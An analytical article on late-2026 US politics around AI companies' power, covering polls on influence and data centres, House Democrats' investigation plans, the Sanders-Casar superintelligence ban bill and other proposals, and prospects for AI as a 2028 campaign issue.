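Investors have their own version of the libertarian argument. In their 2024 "Little Tech" agenda, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argued that start-ups keep large companies in check and that costly regulation protects those companies. Their remedy for concentrated power does not make government stronger. However, their firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the cost of compute would keep most start-ups from building frontier models even without regulation.

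The Trump administration argues that restrictions on American companies would help China. A democratic version of this argument is that Americans can vote out a president who is too friendly to OpenAI, but would have no say over a Chinese company that led the world in AI. Trump also got the companies to sign the September Accord within weeks of their call for oversight, while Congress passed nothing. But to accept this case, voters would have to trust the president's private dealings with the companies. The China argument may also persuade few people. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where Republicans most needed it to.

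One of those private dealings became a scandal in November. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia after news of his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him later that month under pressure from Trump, according to thinkbigpicture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) reports that Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked at a hearing whether wealthy business leaders get preferential treatment. Some Republicans also wanted to know who in government had spoken to the board. Critics cite the episode as proof of the industry's hold on Washington, but a president who can influence who runs a company has considerable power over it.

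### What people say when pollsters ask about power

Few pollsters have asked directly about the companies' power. In a poll published in December 2025, Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for stricter technology rules. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 81% of Democrats, 81% of independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that "large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy". People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so fewer would probably have said "too much" if they had been asked to choose between "too much", "too little" and "about right".

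CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May about possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities chose scientific progress or making tasks simpler. Someone could suspect the companies' motives without thinking they control the government. Two-thirds of the sample also doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. People who distrust the companies may therefore be reluctant to give officials more power over AI.

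Most other polls cover different worries, which campaigners often combine into a single "backlash". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey on the pace of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll on several risks. The exit polls covered AI's overall effect and data centres, the latter reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

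| Worry | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' influence on policy | 2,257 likely voters, published December 2025 | 74-81% in each party group say "too much" |
| Pace of development | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | 64% say too quick, 8% too slow |
| Hacking | US adults, autumn 2026 | 73% see a high risk |
| Job losses | Same poll | 65% see a high risk |
| Economic inequality | Same poll | 54% see a high risk |
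| Human extinction | Same poll | 33% see a high risk |
| Effect on society | Voters in the NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Two-thirds expect more harm than help |
| Local data centres | Thousands of voters in the CBS exit poll | Big majorities oppose one in their community |

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of worry about corporate power, because earlier CBS polling linked that opposition to concerns about the environment and local resources. Lehane thinks data centres became a proxy for several concerns, including corporate power, but nobody has measured how much of the opposition comes from each concern.

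In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. Yet 74% of Republicans in the Tavern survey thought technology companies had too much influence. Comparing separate polls is risky, but these results suggest that Republicans are more receptive to complaints about influence than about wealth. Hawley's argument may therefore persuade more of them than Sanders's.

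### How much voters care

AI appears much more important to voters when they can rate many issues as very important than when they must choose one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data-centre construction was very important or the most important issue to them, according to Stokel-Walker. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. When the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, and 22% named the economy.

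Voters' priorities were similar after the election. In Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), 23% of midterm voters said inflation and living costs had mattered most to their choice, while 10% each named democracy and jobs. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and the state of democracy also ranked at the top in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters.

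Critics have a better way to reach voters if they talk about corruption. Roughly nine in ten voters told CBS News (2026) exit pollsters that government corruption was a major factor in their vote, about as many as named the cost of living. A candidate who describes the companies' power as corruption can appeal to a concern voters already have, without first persuading them to care about AI policy.

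### What the new majority plans

House Democrats are already moving in that direction. On 3 December, Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries' *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE ON CORRUPTION* (2026) promised the largest coordinated congressional effort against corruption ever. Jeffries had earlier promised an investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, collect similar promises from other members:

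- Casar and 36 colleagues asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate what they describe as Google's plan to cut off search for schools that disable its AI for students.
- Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 26 colleagues demanded answers from 12 companies, including Palantir, about their work for the Department of Homeland Security.
- Jim Himes of Connecticut said the House Intelligence Committee would keep investigating how Nvidia's best chips reached China.

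The new majority is much more likely to investigate than to pass laws, because it will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027 but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Hearings can produce little more than angry exchanges with chief executives, but a subpoena could obtain internal emails that would help prove or disprove capture.

Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI, which would be temporary and cover only that subject. Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois discussed the idea with Jeffries around the start of September, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a Senate equivalent, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The House could create its committee without the Senate or the president. The committee would bring together members who know the subject, but earlier AI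 working groups produced proposals and road maps without leading to a major law. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little followed.

Democrats who prefer hearings to legislation may face questions about their own ties to AI companies. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report that a Jeffries staffer had used Anthropic's Claude to build a program that generated political advice. A September memo from the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating the former Anthropic researcher's warning, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence that the donations influenced him.

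### The bills

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily do so after modification. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would:

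- permanently ban the development and use of such systems;
- pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models;
- have that agency monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities;
- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains.

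The first definition would lead companies and officials to dispute what counts as a "broad range", because the best models already outperform most people at some mathematics and programming.

Sanders presents the bill as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would take one major decision away from them, but it would leave their existing wealth, contracts and political donations alone, and a pause might preserve the lead of today's largest companies. The new agency would answer to the president, and an administration that punished Anthropic through procurement law could use the agency's power to approve or reject models for similar purposes.

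The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it will still be unlikely to pass in the next one. More modest ideas have support in both parties. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is working on a bill that would make developers test models with government experts for nuclear and biological risks, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said he hopes it will advance. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

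Other proposals address the companies' wealth. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would tax leading AI companies to pay for training and unemployment benefits, and Gallego would use taxes on the technology industry to fund public jobs for displaced workers. On 29 October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

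None of these proposals appears to limit what AI companies can spend on lobbying or elections. Politicians who complain about the companies' power mostly propose remedies for dangerous models and lost jobs.

### Why the national laboratories are rarely mentioned

The national laboratories seem to play little part in this public argument. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill does not mention them, and neither do the two polling questions about the companies' power. The laboratories' dealings with AI companies have come up mainly in committee, for example when House members questioned Darío Gil about data and the choice of partners. One of those members was Foster, a physicist who worked at Fermilab, a national laboratory, before entering Congress. He now wants the AI select committee.

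Zoe Lofgren of California, who is due to chair the House science committee, told FedScoop that the committee would examine the administration's cuts to Energy Department grants. She also wants legislation on AI, fusion and quantum technology, according to the article, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her main complaint is that the administration is damaging public science, rather than that companies are gaining control of it.

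The laboratories are probably absent from the debate because few voters can see what is at stake. A data centre may affect its neighbours' electricity bills, but an agreement about unpublished materials data does not obviously harm anyone. Much of the work is secret, the companies' credits look like gifts, and members of both parties value the jobs at laboratories in their states. This could change if a leaked contract showed that a company had trained a profitable model on unpublished public data without paying for it. Sanders could then attack the private profit, and Hawley the security risk.

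### Will it be a leading issue in 2028?

Politicians' interest in AI grew quickly in 2026. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that in August, likely Democratic candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause in AI development. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders had responded with calls for legislation. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes how, by late October, Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally support for 2028.

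Campaigns had already begun to spend money on AI. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic midterm advertising, just behind foreign policy, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also point out that abortion and gun safety can swing elections without being top-five issues for most voters, because a small group cares intensely about them. AI could swing elections in the same way. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

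Lehane goes further and calls AI the number-one issue of 2028, and Brad Carson of Public First expects it to test candidates in both parties. Both work for organisations that become more important if politicians believe this, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat. More than 40 times as many voters would have to name AI for it to match the economy in the Times/Siena question.

Inflation, a recession or the war with Iran could easily overshadow AI in the campaign. AI's own effects could also draw attention away from the companies' power. If models replace millions of workers, many voters will describe the problem as jobs or the economy. If an AI system causes a disaster, the campaign will probably be about safety. And if both nominees attack the companies in similar terms, the issue will give voters who dislike the companies little reason to prefer either nominee.

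Without a definition of a leading issue, almost any campaign will seem to confirm the forecast. AI could reasonably count as one if at least 5% of voters name it first in an open question in autumn 2028, about ten times the 2026 level, and it is among the top three advertising topics for both parties. The companies' power would need a separate test. The nominees would have to disagree over a remedy aimed at that power, such as breaking up companies or limiting their political spending, and many of the voters who name AI would have to give the companies' power as their reason. The first outcome is quite possible after the changes of 2026. The second is unlikely unless candidates start proposing such remedies, and checking it would require pollsters to ask voters why they named AI.
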